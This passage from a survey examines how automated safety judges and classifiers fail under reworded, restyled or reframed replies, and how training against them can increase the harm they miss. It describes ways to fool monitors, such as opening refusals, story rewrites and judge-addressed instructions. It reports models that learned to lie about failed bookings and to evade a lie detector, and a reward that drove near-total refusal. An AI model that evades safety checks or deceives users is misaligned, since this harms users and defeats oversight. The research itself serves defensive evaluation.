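A judge may also be too lenient towards a related model. On a random subset of 150 replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both called 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's replies safe, but Gemini 2.5 Flash called 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe, while GPT-4o called 18% safe. This is only weak evidence of bias, because with about 50 replies per model, the difference is four replies.

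Pal tested which of his conclusions depended on the classifier's errors by subtracting each model's share of unclear replies from its attack success rate, as if the classifier had wrongly counted all of them as successes. The small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still averaged about 40%, against 16% for the large ones. Phi-3.5-mini's rate fell from 25.4% to 16.2%, close to Llama 3.1 70B's 15.3%. The broad difference between small and large models remains after this adjustment, but the original eight-point gap between Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B may come from how the classifier handled incoherent replies.

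## Verdicts that change with wording, style and framing

Pal's small target models differed from the large ones both in what they wrote and in how they wrote it, so we can't tell from his results which difference misled the classifier. A cleaner test keeps a reply's content fixed and changes only its wording, its style or the text around it. For example, a judge that labels a recipe for dog poison unsafe should still do so when an apology precedes it, because the apology doesn't make the recipe any safer.

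### Flip rate and noise floor

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge's flip rate as the share of its correct verdicts that change when the replies are restyled. If a judge correctly labels 200 harmful replies unsafe, but labels 20 of them safe once each begins with a disclaimer, its flip rate for that disclaimer is 10%. The rate excludes replies that the judge originally got wrong, so it counts only new errors.

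A judge sometimes gives different verdicts on identical input, and the noise floor is how often this happens. To measure it, Zhou and colleagues scored each original reply three times and counted the replies that didn't get the same verdict every time. They treat a flip rate as real only if its whole confidence interval lies above this floor. The rule is a little strict, because a flip compares only two verdicts, and three independent verdicts disagree 1.5 times as often as two.

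A judge can change its verdict when a test is repeated, even with its temperature set to zero so that it always picks its most likely answer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had eleven prompted judges pick the safer of two replies, then repeated the test. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, GPT-4o 3.1%, and Mistral's 8x7B none. This happens partly because servers process requests in batches and use slightly different numerical routines depending on the batch. The resulting rounding differences matter only when two answers are almost equally likely. Most of the changes cancelled out, and overall win rates moved by at most 0.6 percentage points.

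### The same content in another style

Eiras and colleagues instructed a Mistral model to rewrite their 100 JailbreakBench replies as bullet points, as news and as stories while keeping the information. They then collected new human labels from someone who couldn't see the old ones. The new labels matched the old ones for all of the bullet-point and story versions and 99% of the news versions. This is surprisingly high, since the three experts who labelled the originals for Chao and colleagues agreed with one another only about 95% of the time. The table shows each judge's false negative rate.

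| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Half of the replies were unsafe, so each step of 0.02 is one reply. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 unsafe originals and 18 of the stories, which is unlikely to be chance. WildGuard went from one miss to six, which is weaker evidence, because five flips would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. (The paper's text puts WildGuard's increase at 0.12, but its table gives 0.10.)

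The HarmBench classifier's false positive rate also fell, from 0.22 to 0.14, when replies were told as stories, so the style seems to have lowered its scores for both safe and unsafe replies. If half of a model's replies were unsafe, a classifier with these error rates would flag 55% of the originals and 39% of the same replies told as stories. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, wrongly flagged three more of the 50 safe replies when they were told as stories.

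A yes-or-no label doesn't measure how much usable detail survived the rewriting. Some stories may have been harmful but vaguer than the originals, which would partly excuse the errors of a judge that looks for concrete instructions. Eiras and colleagues work for Dynamo AI, which sells guardrails and could benefit from evidence that free judges are weak. But all four judges and the original replies are public, so other researchers can repeat the test.

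### Framing added to an unchanged reply

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem of lost detail by leaving the replies unchanged. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from published jailbreak attempts and added a fixed passage before or after each. Six of their nine framings made harmful replies sound safer, for instance with a disclaimer, moral reflection or a closing warning. The other three made refusals sound dangerous.

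The table gives flip rates on harmful replies, in percent, for seven of the eight judges tested, leaving out a keyword rule. Two rows show GPT-4o-mini with different grading prompts. "Tone only" is the highest rate among four framings that add commentary but no new claim.

| Judge | Opening refusal | Educational setting | Tone only | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 19.9 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
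| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Most of these judges rarely changed their verdicts, but two had a serious weakness. With the general prompt, an opening refusal flipped 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts. An educational setting flipped 34 of Llama Guard 4's 277. The framing that misled each judge most had much less effect on the other. None of the nine framings gave gpt-oss-safeguard-20b a flip rate above 1.2%, which is within its noise floor.

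Running the judge again doesn't help much. A majority vote over three runs lowered GPT-4o-mini's flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 was more consistent across runs, and 11.9% of its correct verdicts flipped on all three. Its noise floor is less certain than the others because Zhou and colleagues had to estimate it by scoring framed replies repeatedly.

Changing the grading prompt helped far more. The general prompt already told GPT-4o-mini to judge content rather than tone, and warned that a reply can refuse at first and still be unsafe. A shorter prompt told it to ignore framing and grade only whether the reply contained specific, actionable harmful content. This cut the flip rate for the opening refusal to 1.7%. The prompts differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

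Framings that changed only the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on average and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. These rates are several times the judges' noise floors but much smaller than the headline figures. An opening refusal is arguably a change of content too, because it changes what the message asserts, but it doesn't remove a poison recipe from the reply. Two people reviewed 100 of the flips and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled a reply as a refusal although it contained usable harmful content.

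The opening refusal flipped 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on replies from Vicuna-13B, 26% for Llama 2 7B, and 8% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If all four models habitually refused before complying, this judge would make Vicuna look safer relative to GPT-4 than it is. The flips also varied by subject, from 46% of verdicts on disinformation to none of the 17 on malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code.

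Framing can also correct a verdict. A closing warning that the material was dangerous led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful replies it had missed, and reversed none of its correct verdicts. The effect on a benchmark's reported rate depends on changes in both directions, but a flip rate leaves out these corrections.

The results for the keyword rule don't fit the paper's description of it. The paper says the rule marks any reply containing a stock refusal phrase as safe. Adding a refusal should therefore have flipped the verdict on every harmful reply the rule had flagged, but the paper reports a flip rate of zero. Either the description or the figure must be wrong. This error doesn't affect the results for the other judges.

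### Judges that resist one change and fail another

Gao ran a similar test with four framings on HarmBench's validation replies, counting a verdict as flipped if any of the four changed it. The HarmBench classifier had a flip rate of 3.4%. The three small prompted judges had flip rates of 57% (Phi-3.5-mini), 83% (Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters) and 100% (Qwen2.5 with 3 billion).

The two Qwen figures rest on 47 and 16 replies, because these judges had recognised so few harmful replies. A judge that calls 94% of harmful replies safe probably flags the rest by a narrow margin, so almost any reassuring text could reverse its verdict. Phi-3.5-mini is a fairer test because it had correctly flagged 175 replies, and an opening refusal alone flipped 39% of those verdicts. Two annotators reviewed 80 flips and concluded that the harmful content remained in every case, although the opening refusal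 had at first misled one of them in two cases.

The HarmBench classifier seems to depend on the wording of the harmful passage itself, so rewriting that passage affects its verdicts more than adding text around it. This would explain why the classifier was stable under Gao's framings but did poorly on stories. One of Gao's framings also presented the reply as fiction, but it did so by adding an introduction before the original words, and it flipped only 1.5% of the classifier's correct verdicts. For the stories, Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite every sentence.

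WildGuard coped fairly well with the changes of style, but not when Eiras and colleagues also placed long refusals before and after each reply. It had been the most accurate of the four classifiers on the original replies, but it labelled all 100 of the altered ones safe, raising its false negative rate from 0.02 to 1.00. The added refusals also raised Llama Guard 3's rate from 0.04 to 0.28 and ShieldGemma's from 0.50 to 0.90, while the HarmBench classifier's stayed at 0.12.

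A judge that resists ready-made framings may still fail against deliberate optimisation. In Gao's study, such optimisation flipped 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts from the HarmBench classifier.

### Paraphrases

Even ordinary rewording can change a verdict. In *When Meaning Doesn't Matter* (2025), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Pinneri and Louizos found that guard models often give very different scores to replies that differ only in phrasing. Their longer paper, *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), compares two refusals. A guard model gave a safety score of 0.98 to one that apologised and said the model couldn't answer. It gave 0.41 to one that said the model couldn't engage in unsafe conversations, and so labelled that refusal unsafe. The word "unsafe" may have lowered the score, and "poison" might do the same in a refusal to help poison a dog.

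Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models: a larger and a smaller version of each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. A small Qwen model paraphrased each reply several times and discarded any versions it judged to have a different meaning. The researchers counted the replies for which at least one paraphrase received a different label. With every guard model, this happened to fewer than 1% of replies whose original version had a safety score of 0.75 or more. It happened to between 36% and 75% of those whose original scored 0.25 or less.

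The second range exaggerates the problem. Round rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few replies scored so low. Counting a reply if *any* paraphrase flips also inflates the figure. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of flipping, about 40% of replies would count as flipped.

The Qwen model was also a poor judge of meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, people rated about a third of the pairs it accepted as equivalent as not close in meaning, although a stricter confidence cutoff reduced that share. In one published example, a stiff sentence about people being required to return to their own jurisdictions became a familiar anti-immigrant phrase. Llama Guard 3's safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02, and many people would say the lower score was correct.

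Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to be more consistent. For each set of paraphrases, they computed one target score and fine-tuned the model to give every version a score close to it. When they used the average score as the target, the models flipped less often but drifted towards labelling everything safe and became less accurate. A low flip rate is no evidence of accuracy by itself, because a judge that labels everything safe never flips. Pinneri and Louizos preferred a target that usually lies below the middle of the scores, except when a few unusually low ones pull the average down. Training with this target cut the average flip rate by about 58% and raised accuracy on human-labelled BeaverTails replies for five of the six models.

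The improvement carried over only partly to styles the models hadn't seen in training, including mock-Shakespearean and legal language. In these styles, the larger Granite Guardian's flip rate on replies it had confidently called safe rose from 19% to 27% after training, and the larger Llama Guard's rose from 6% to 10%. Both ShieldGemma models improved at every level of confidence.

The paper also reports that temperature scaling, which makes a classifier's probabilities more or less extreme without retraining it, cut ShieldGemma's flip rate on uncertain replies from 50% to 3%. But temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't change any label or the total number of flips. The rate among "uncertain" replies must have fallen because different replies now counted as uncertain.

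### Why an apology can look like evidence of safety

A classifier learns whatever features separate safe from unsafe examples in its training data, including some that have no effect on harm. When chatbots refuse a request, they tend to apologise and offer to help with something else, and when they correct misinformation, they tend to cite sources. Swearing, names of weapons and cheerful agreement are more common in harmful replies. The training labels don't show which of these features matter, just as they didn't show that the word "gay" was a misleading clue.

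Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of safe replies and 5% of harmful ones begin with an apology. A classifier that treats the apology as independent evidence multiplies the odds that the reply is safe by 16. The apology would then lower a reply's probability of being unsafe from 90% to 36%, below the usual threshold. This rule would improve the classifier's accuracy on ordinary replies, but it fails when a model apologises and then gives the harmful instructions anyway.

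Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested how strongly such features affect prompted judges. They showed each judge a reply and a copy of it with one addition, and asked which was safer or whether they were tied. The right answer was always a tie. When the addition was an apology, GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the apologetic version (the share of wins minus the share of losses) was 97 percentage points. GPT-4o's was 83 and Llama 3 70B's was 66. Command R preferred the version without the apology, at −49, and Command R Plus was almost neutral, at −2. Cohere makes both Command models and employs both researchers.

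When two replies are nearly tied, even a slight preference can decide every comparison, so a judge that nearly always prefers the apologetic copy might still call both versions unsafe if asked about each alone. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared replies from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's replies. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 points. The order in which the judge saw the two replies had a larger effect, of up to 29 points.

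Other features had less influence than expected. Longer wording with the same meaning changed win rates by at most 2 points. Earlier studies had found that judges favour long answers, but the longer answers in those studies often contained more information. An invented source tended to count slightly against a reply, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Spelling, negation and quotation in RoBERTa-based classifiers

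Most of the evidence on RoBERTa comes from hate speech and toxicity detection, where people often change spellings to avoid filters. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), deleting 15% of characters lowered an ordinary RoBERTa classifier's F1 from 97.5% to 76.2%. Abbreviating 30% of the words lowered F1 by less than one point, and slang had almost no effect. The ToxiGen project's RoBERTa classifier did better in *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), where typos in the verbs of one hateful sentence template reduced its accuracy from 100% to 92.75%.

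RoBERTa can encode any misspelling, but it usually splits an altered word into unfamiliar pieces that may never have appeared in the training text people labelled toxic. Common abbreviations and slang don't have this problem if they appeared often enough in training. The unusual spellings of some dialects could cause the same problem.

Real users don't change letters at random, and in *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) tested classifiers on misspellings that people had used on social media. They used a BERT classifier to find the word that contributed most to each toxic comment's score, replaced it with one of these misspellings, and kept 1,339 comments in which crowdworkers found the change convincing. At a threshold of 0.5, a RoBERTa classifier caught 91.5% of the original comments but less than 56% of the altered ones. Perspective's detection rate fell from 81.4% to 67.2%. Correcting the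 spelling first wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the best of four correctors restored only about three-quarters of the altered words.

Misspelling mostly causes false negatives, while negation and quotation cause false positives. For *Multilingual HateCheck*, researchers fine-tuned a relative of RoBERTa on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, after another team had pretrained it further on tweets. The classifier's accuracy on negated hateful statements ranged from 10% in Hindi to 44% in Mandarin. On sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, accuracy ranged from 10% in Arabic to 61% in Polish. The classifier was far better at recognising hate with altered spelling, and caught 95% of the French examples with digits or symbols in place of letters. A classifier that reacts to hateful words almost regardless of context would produce this pattern.

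Better training data can remove much of this weakness. For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), annotators wrote about 40,000 entries over four rounds, trying to fool a RoBERTa-base classifier. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round, and its accuracy on the English HateCheck rose from 60% to about 95%, with 93% on harmless sentences. So the failures on negation and quotation aren't an inherent limit of small encoders.

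The HateCheck result probably overstates the improvement, because HateCheck tests misspelling, negation and quotation of hate, which the researchers had asked annotators to use in the second round. In the last round, 27.7% of the annotators' entries still fooled the classifier, down from 54.7% in the first, although the annotators had also become better at fooling it.

Larger models have trouble with quotation too. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), prompted language models struggled most with the HateCheck statements that challenge hate. Swearing may also cause false positives in chatbot text. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) noticed that jailbroken models often swear even when they write nothing hateful.

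### Dedicated classifiers and prompted judges

Gao recommends dedicated classifiers partly because they resist framing better. The HarmBench classifier did resist it better than three small chat models, but this doesn't hold for all dedicated classifiers. Framing affected Llama Guard 4, a dedicated guard model, much more than it affected Claude Haiku 4.5, a general chat model with a prompt. WildGuard's failure on surrounding refusals was also worse than any flip rate that Zhou and colleagues measured for a language model.

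Prompted judges can mistake text in the reply for instructions, a weakness that most dedicated classifiers share only slightly. They read their instructions and the reply as one text, so they may follow a passage in the reply that addresses the judge. Eiras and colleagues tested this on Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model that Atla built for general grading. Adding such a passage reduced its accuracy from 89% to 10%, but raised the false negative rates of the four dedicated judges by at most 0.02. A fine-tuned classifier is less likely to follow the passage because it has learned to produce a label whatever the text says.

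On the other hand, a prompted judge is easier to repair. The change that removed most of GPT-4o-mini's flips took a few sentences, while a developer who finds a similar fault in a RoBERTa classifier has to collect new examples and retrain it. OpenAI trained the most stable judge in that study, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, specifically to apply a written policy, so it combines the two approaches. It could also write up to 4,000 tokens before giving its verdict, while the general chat models were limited to 16. Its stability may therefore come from reasoning about the reply first.

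A judge that agrees with people more often isn't necessarily more robust. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, the larger model in each family agreed with human annotators more often than the smaller one, but wasn't consistently better at ignoring apologies or the order of the replies. If most safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge can agree with people by recognising apologies.

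Combining judges helps only if their biases differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant assembled a panel of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because Claude and Llama favoured opposite positions when comparing replies. The panel decided by majority vote and was more robust than most of the individual judges. It still favoured apologies, as expected, since two of its three members strongly favoured them.

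## Training and filtering a model for low harm scores

A judge's errors affect only the measurement when it scores finished replies for a benchmark, but they also affect the model's outputs once developers use its verdicts to filter or train the model.

### Four ways to select for a low score

The simplest use of a classifier is to filter training data by scoring every document and discarding those above a threshold. The developer then keeps the harmful documents that the classifier misses and loses the harmless ones it flags. Filtering happens once, on text that people wrote for other reasons, so it doesn't create new kinds of text for the classifier to miss.

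A system can also sample several replies from a model and return the one with the lowest harm score. Suppose a chatbot drafts four answers to the question about poisoning the neighbour's dog. One is a blunt refusal, and another apologises before giving the recipe. A classifier that treats apologies as a sign of safety may give the second answer a lower harm score than the refusal. The more replies the system samples, the more likely it is to find one that the classifier misjudges.

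Steering methods intervene while the model is writing. PPLM ("plug and play language models") trains a small toxicity classifier on the model's hidden states, the numbers in its intermediate layers. Before each token, it adjusts those numbers in the direction that lowers the predicted toxicity. The prediction can fall because the text becomes less toxic or because it moves towards something the classifier wrongly scores as harmless.

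Reinforcement learning applies the most pressure because it changes the model itself. If the classifier misses a harmful reply and the reply earns a high reward, training makes similar replies more common, and the next round starts from the changed model. A way of evading the classifier that first appeared in one reply out of a thousand can become frequent.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose 90% of a model's outputs are safe, 8% are unsafe and detected by the classifier, and 2% are unsafe but missed. If there are no false positives, the measured unsafe rate is 8% and the true rate is 10%. A filter then removes everything the classifier detects. Of every 100 outputs, 92 remain, and 2 of those are unsafe, so the measured rate falls to 0% and the true rate falls to 2.2%.

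Filtering has cut the share of unsafe outputs by more than three-quarters. But the classifier's recall has fallen from 80% to zero, although the classifier hasn't changed. If a developer uses it again to test the filtered outputs, the measured unsafe rate will be 0% whether the true rate is 2.2% or 20%.

Filtering can't add to the missed outputs, but training can if they earn reward for other reasons. Developers usually combine a harm score with a measure of helpfulness or user approval, and a polite, detailed answer to a dangerous question may do well on that measure. Training usually also includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

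new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose training eliminates the detectable outputs, all safe outputs earn the same reward, and missed unsafe outputs earn *a* more than that. The true unsafe rate is then

2e^(a/λ) / (90 + 2e^(a/λ))

If *a* equals λ, the rate is 5.7%. At 1.6 times λ it is 10%, the same as before training, and at 3 times λ it is 31%. The rate measured by the classifier is 0% in every case. If missed outputs receive less reward than safe ones, *a* is negative and training makes missed outputs rarer, so the result depends on the rest of the reward.

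A model trained for low harm scores might only change how it words dangerous answers. In framing tests by Zhou and colleagues, an opening refusal caused GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, to miss about a fifth of harmful replies. Rewarding a model based on that judge's scores would create an incentive to refuse first and then answer.

### Detoxifying a language model in 2021

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested filtering and steering on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that continued text, and asked people to check the results. The first method removed web pages from the training data if their Perspective score was above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages, respectively. The second method generated up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or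 the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. The third method was PPLM, which steers the model during generation.

For the second method, they trained their own BERT classifier so that Perspective wouldn't both filter the outputs and grade them. But they trained it on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw used in one of its public competitions, so the classifier probably shared some of Perspective's errors.

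For the automatic test, the model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Method | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest training-data filter | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Choosing among up to four outputs | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| PPLM | 5% | 25% | 76% |
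| All three | 0% | 1% | 8% |

Choosing among a few continuations lowered the scores more than discarding 78% of the training data did. The continuations were only 20 tokens long, and cutting a word short could leave a fragment such as "ass", which might raise the score. Welbl and colleagues therefore gave people longer continuations that ended in complete sentences.

At least three annotators from a pool of 49 judged whether each of 300 continuations per setting added to the toxicity of its prompt. The researchers included extra high-scoring examples, which had become rare, and reweighted the ratings to compensate. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, so the annotators often disagreed. Still, average toxicity ratings fell, and they ranked the methods in nearly the same order as Perspective's scores did. About a third of the samples came from the lowest quarter of the score range, so a large increase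 in missed toxicity would probably have shown up in these averages.

High Perspective scores, however, became much less reliable as the interventions grew stronger. People judged a smaller share of the continuations scored above 0.75 to be toxic, and after the strongest interventions most of these continuations were false positives. For example, an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons scored 0.95, and a comparison of truffle oils scored 0.87. The evidence for the three methods combined is limited, because only three samples were in the highest score band.

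The most likely explanation is that toxicity had become rare, which lowers precision even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Across all scores, the correlation between Perspective and the human ratings fell from 0.49 for the original model to 0.30 after the strictest data filter. It fell to 0.17 when the researchers also filtered outputs, but returned to 0.49 when they added PPLM, so stronger intervention didn't always weaken it. Welbl and colleagues conclude that it's unclear whether lowering the score further would reduce toxicity as people judge it.

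### The cost to marginalised groups

Filtering with a toxicity classifier also removed harmless language. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the loss per token, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Before filtering, the losses for sentences about male and female actors were almost identical, at 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering the training data raised the loss more for sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterwards.

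Before filtering, the model had a higher loss on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 versus 4.77). Only 0.07% of the original training documents were in AAE. Filtering widened the gap, as one would expect if the classifier flags AAE too readily.

Filtering also reduced the model's general performance. The strictest filter left the model about as good at predicting text as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use distant context, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Annotators found its writing almost as grammatical and comprehensible as before, so a quick look at the outputs wouldn't have revealed the decline.

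Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the loss per token, so doubling it means the model gives the correct next token half the probability on average. Detoxifying the model with PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

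They also varied the strength of GeDi, which steers a model's word choices with a second, smaller model. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on white-aligned tweets with the same meaning. At the strongest setting, the ratio was almost 400.

Such extreme perplexities are hard to interpret, but crowdworkers also noticed a difference when they compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods that Xu and colleagues tested reduced toxicity, but writing quality suffered more after AAE prompts, and the models tended to change the subject. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones.

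The classifier's bias can also make this damage look like a reason for more filtering. Perspective flagged at least one of the filtered model's 25 continuations for 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of white-aligned prompts. When people rated 100 continuations for each dialect on a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity was 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for white-aligned English, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer who relied on Perspective might filter AAE even more to close a gap that human raters didn't find.

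Among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the original model and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers checked 50 of these continuations and judged about a third to be false positives, a third toxic and a third unclear.

A small change in loss doesn't rule out serious bias. Suppose an output filter lets text about women through only once in 100 million attempts, so the system almost never writes about women. The filter divides the probability of any particular text by at most 100 million, which raises the total loss on that text by at most ln(100 million), or 18.4. For a text of 100 tokens, that is at most about 0.18 per token. Welbl and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss per token rises by at most −ln(ε)/n, where ε is the lowest acceptance rate and n is the number of tokens.

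This kind of damage is even easier to overlook when researchers use the same classifier for training and evaluation. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers who labelled data with Perspective, trained models on those labels and then graded the models with Perspective. If the classifier treats harmless mentions of gay people as toxic, a model that avoids the subject gets a better grade.

### Over-optimising a learned score

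Welbl and colleagues optimised fairly weakly against their classifier when they chose among four outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens as optimisation gets stronger, using reward models, which predict which of two replies people would prefer. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model to score highly on a proxy and tracked its gold score.

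They measured how far the language model had drifted with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely they are under the new model than under the original. Its unit is the nat. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R follows one of two curves:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

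Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Both curves rise and then fall.

The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for four samples and 5.9 for 1,000. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and returns to its starting value at d = 5, or about 200 billion samples. Drift keeps growing as reinforcement learning continues, so a model can pass the peak without an enormous number of samples.

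Larger proxies and more training labels led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters didn't over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion.

Random error alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality. On average, half of any gain in the score is then a gain in true quality, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. A decline requires another kind of error, such as the proxy consistently overrating one type of output.

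*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's choices as a proxy for true quality.

Applying these curves to safety classifiers is an inference, because both studies measured general quality and neither used human judgments as ground truth. Another important difference is that a model can get the maximum safety reward by refusing every request.

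### Models trained against a safety judge

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, with rewards based on a guard model's verdicts. The first version of the reward was 1 if the guard model labelled both the reply and the reasoning before it safe, and 0 otherwise. The second version was a separate model's helpfulness score, capped at −10 for unsafe replies and −5 for refusals.

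The team judged the trained model's outputs with WildGuard and a prompted 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so that the classifier used in training was not also used for testing. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The table gives results with the trained model's reasoning mode turned off.

| Reward | Safe, according to large Qwen3 | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
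|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard verdict only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Guard verdict and helpfulness | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

After training with the combined reward, the model refused less often than before, yet both judges labeled far fewer of its replies unsafe. WildGuard labeled 1.9% of replies unsafe, a drop of about 95%, while the larger judge labeled 13.5% unsafe, a drop of about 74%.

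This pattern could mean that training mostly removed the replies that guard models detect, or that the larger judge is stricter. The report gives no human labels that could settle the question. Even by the stricter count, the unsafe rate fell by almost three-quarters, so these results don't show that missed harm grew.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to make a booking for a user and the tool failed. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

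The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it judged harmful before training on the rest. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the lies but missed this new tactic, which the feedback rewarded.

Williams and colleagues tried four versions of this filter, including one with a five-point harm scale and one that used the flagged conversations as negative examples, but none was clearly the best. In conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter removed much of the harmful material from the training data, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed.

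Standard tests of toxicity and of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often showed no change in the trained models. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The users in this study were language models, and talking someone out of a trip is mild compared with explaining how to poison a dog. Still, the study shows a model switching from a harm the judge detected to one it missed.

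*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) measured how such a switch depends on the judge's recall. The judge was a lie detector that used a language model's internal activations, so the evidence applies to safety classifiers only by analogy. But the incentives were similar to those in the example of the missed 2%. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful reply 1, and a detected lie −1. Cundy and Gleave generated preference labels from these scores, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train Llama 3.1 8B.

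The trained model lied in 8% of its replies with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and in 93% with one that caught 57%. The change came at a detection rate of roughly 70% to 75%. If the model had lied indiscriminately, a lie would have earned 2 − 3t points on average, where t is the detection rate, and lying would have been worthwhile only when t was below one-third. Lying was worthwhile at much higher detection rates because the model learned which lies the detector missed.

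Scoring harmless replies as harmful can also distort training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model, or learned harm score, in an earlier training method, Safe RLHF, for giving high scores to some harmless replies because they contained phrases such as "lock picking". Training a model to lower such a score can teach it to avoid a subject even when its answer would be harmless.

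There is little direct evidence on whether training a model against a safety classifier increases the harm the classifier misses. A full test would train a model using a safety classifier's verdict as a reward, give it another reason to produce harmful outputs, and have people label the outputs the classifier passes. Welbl and colleagues had human labels but didn't use reinforcement learning. The Qwen3Guard team used reinforcement learning but relied on automatic judges. Williams and colleagues used a prompted judge to filter training data, and Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector. Together, these studies make it likely that training can increase the harm a safety classifier misses, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

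### Limits on drift

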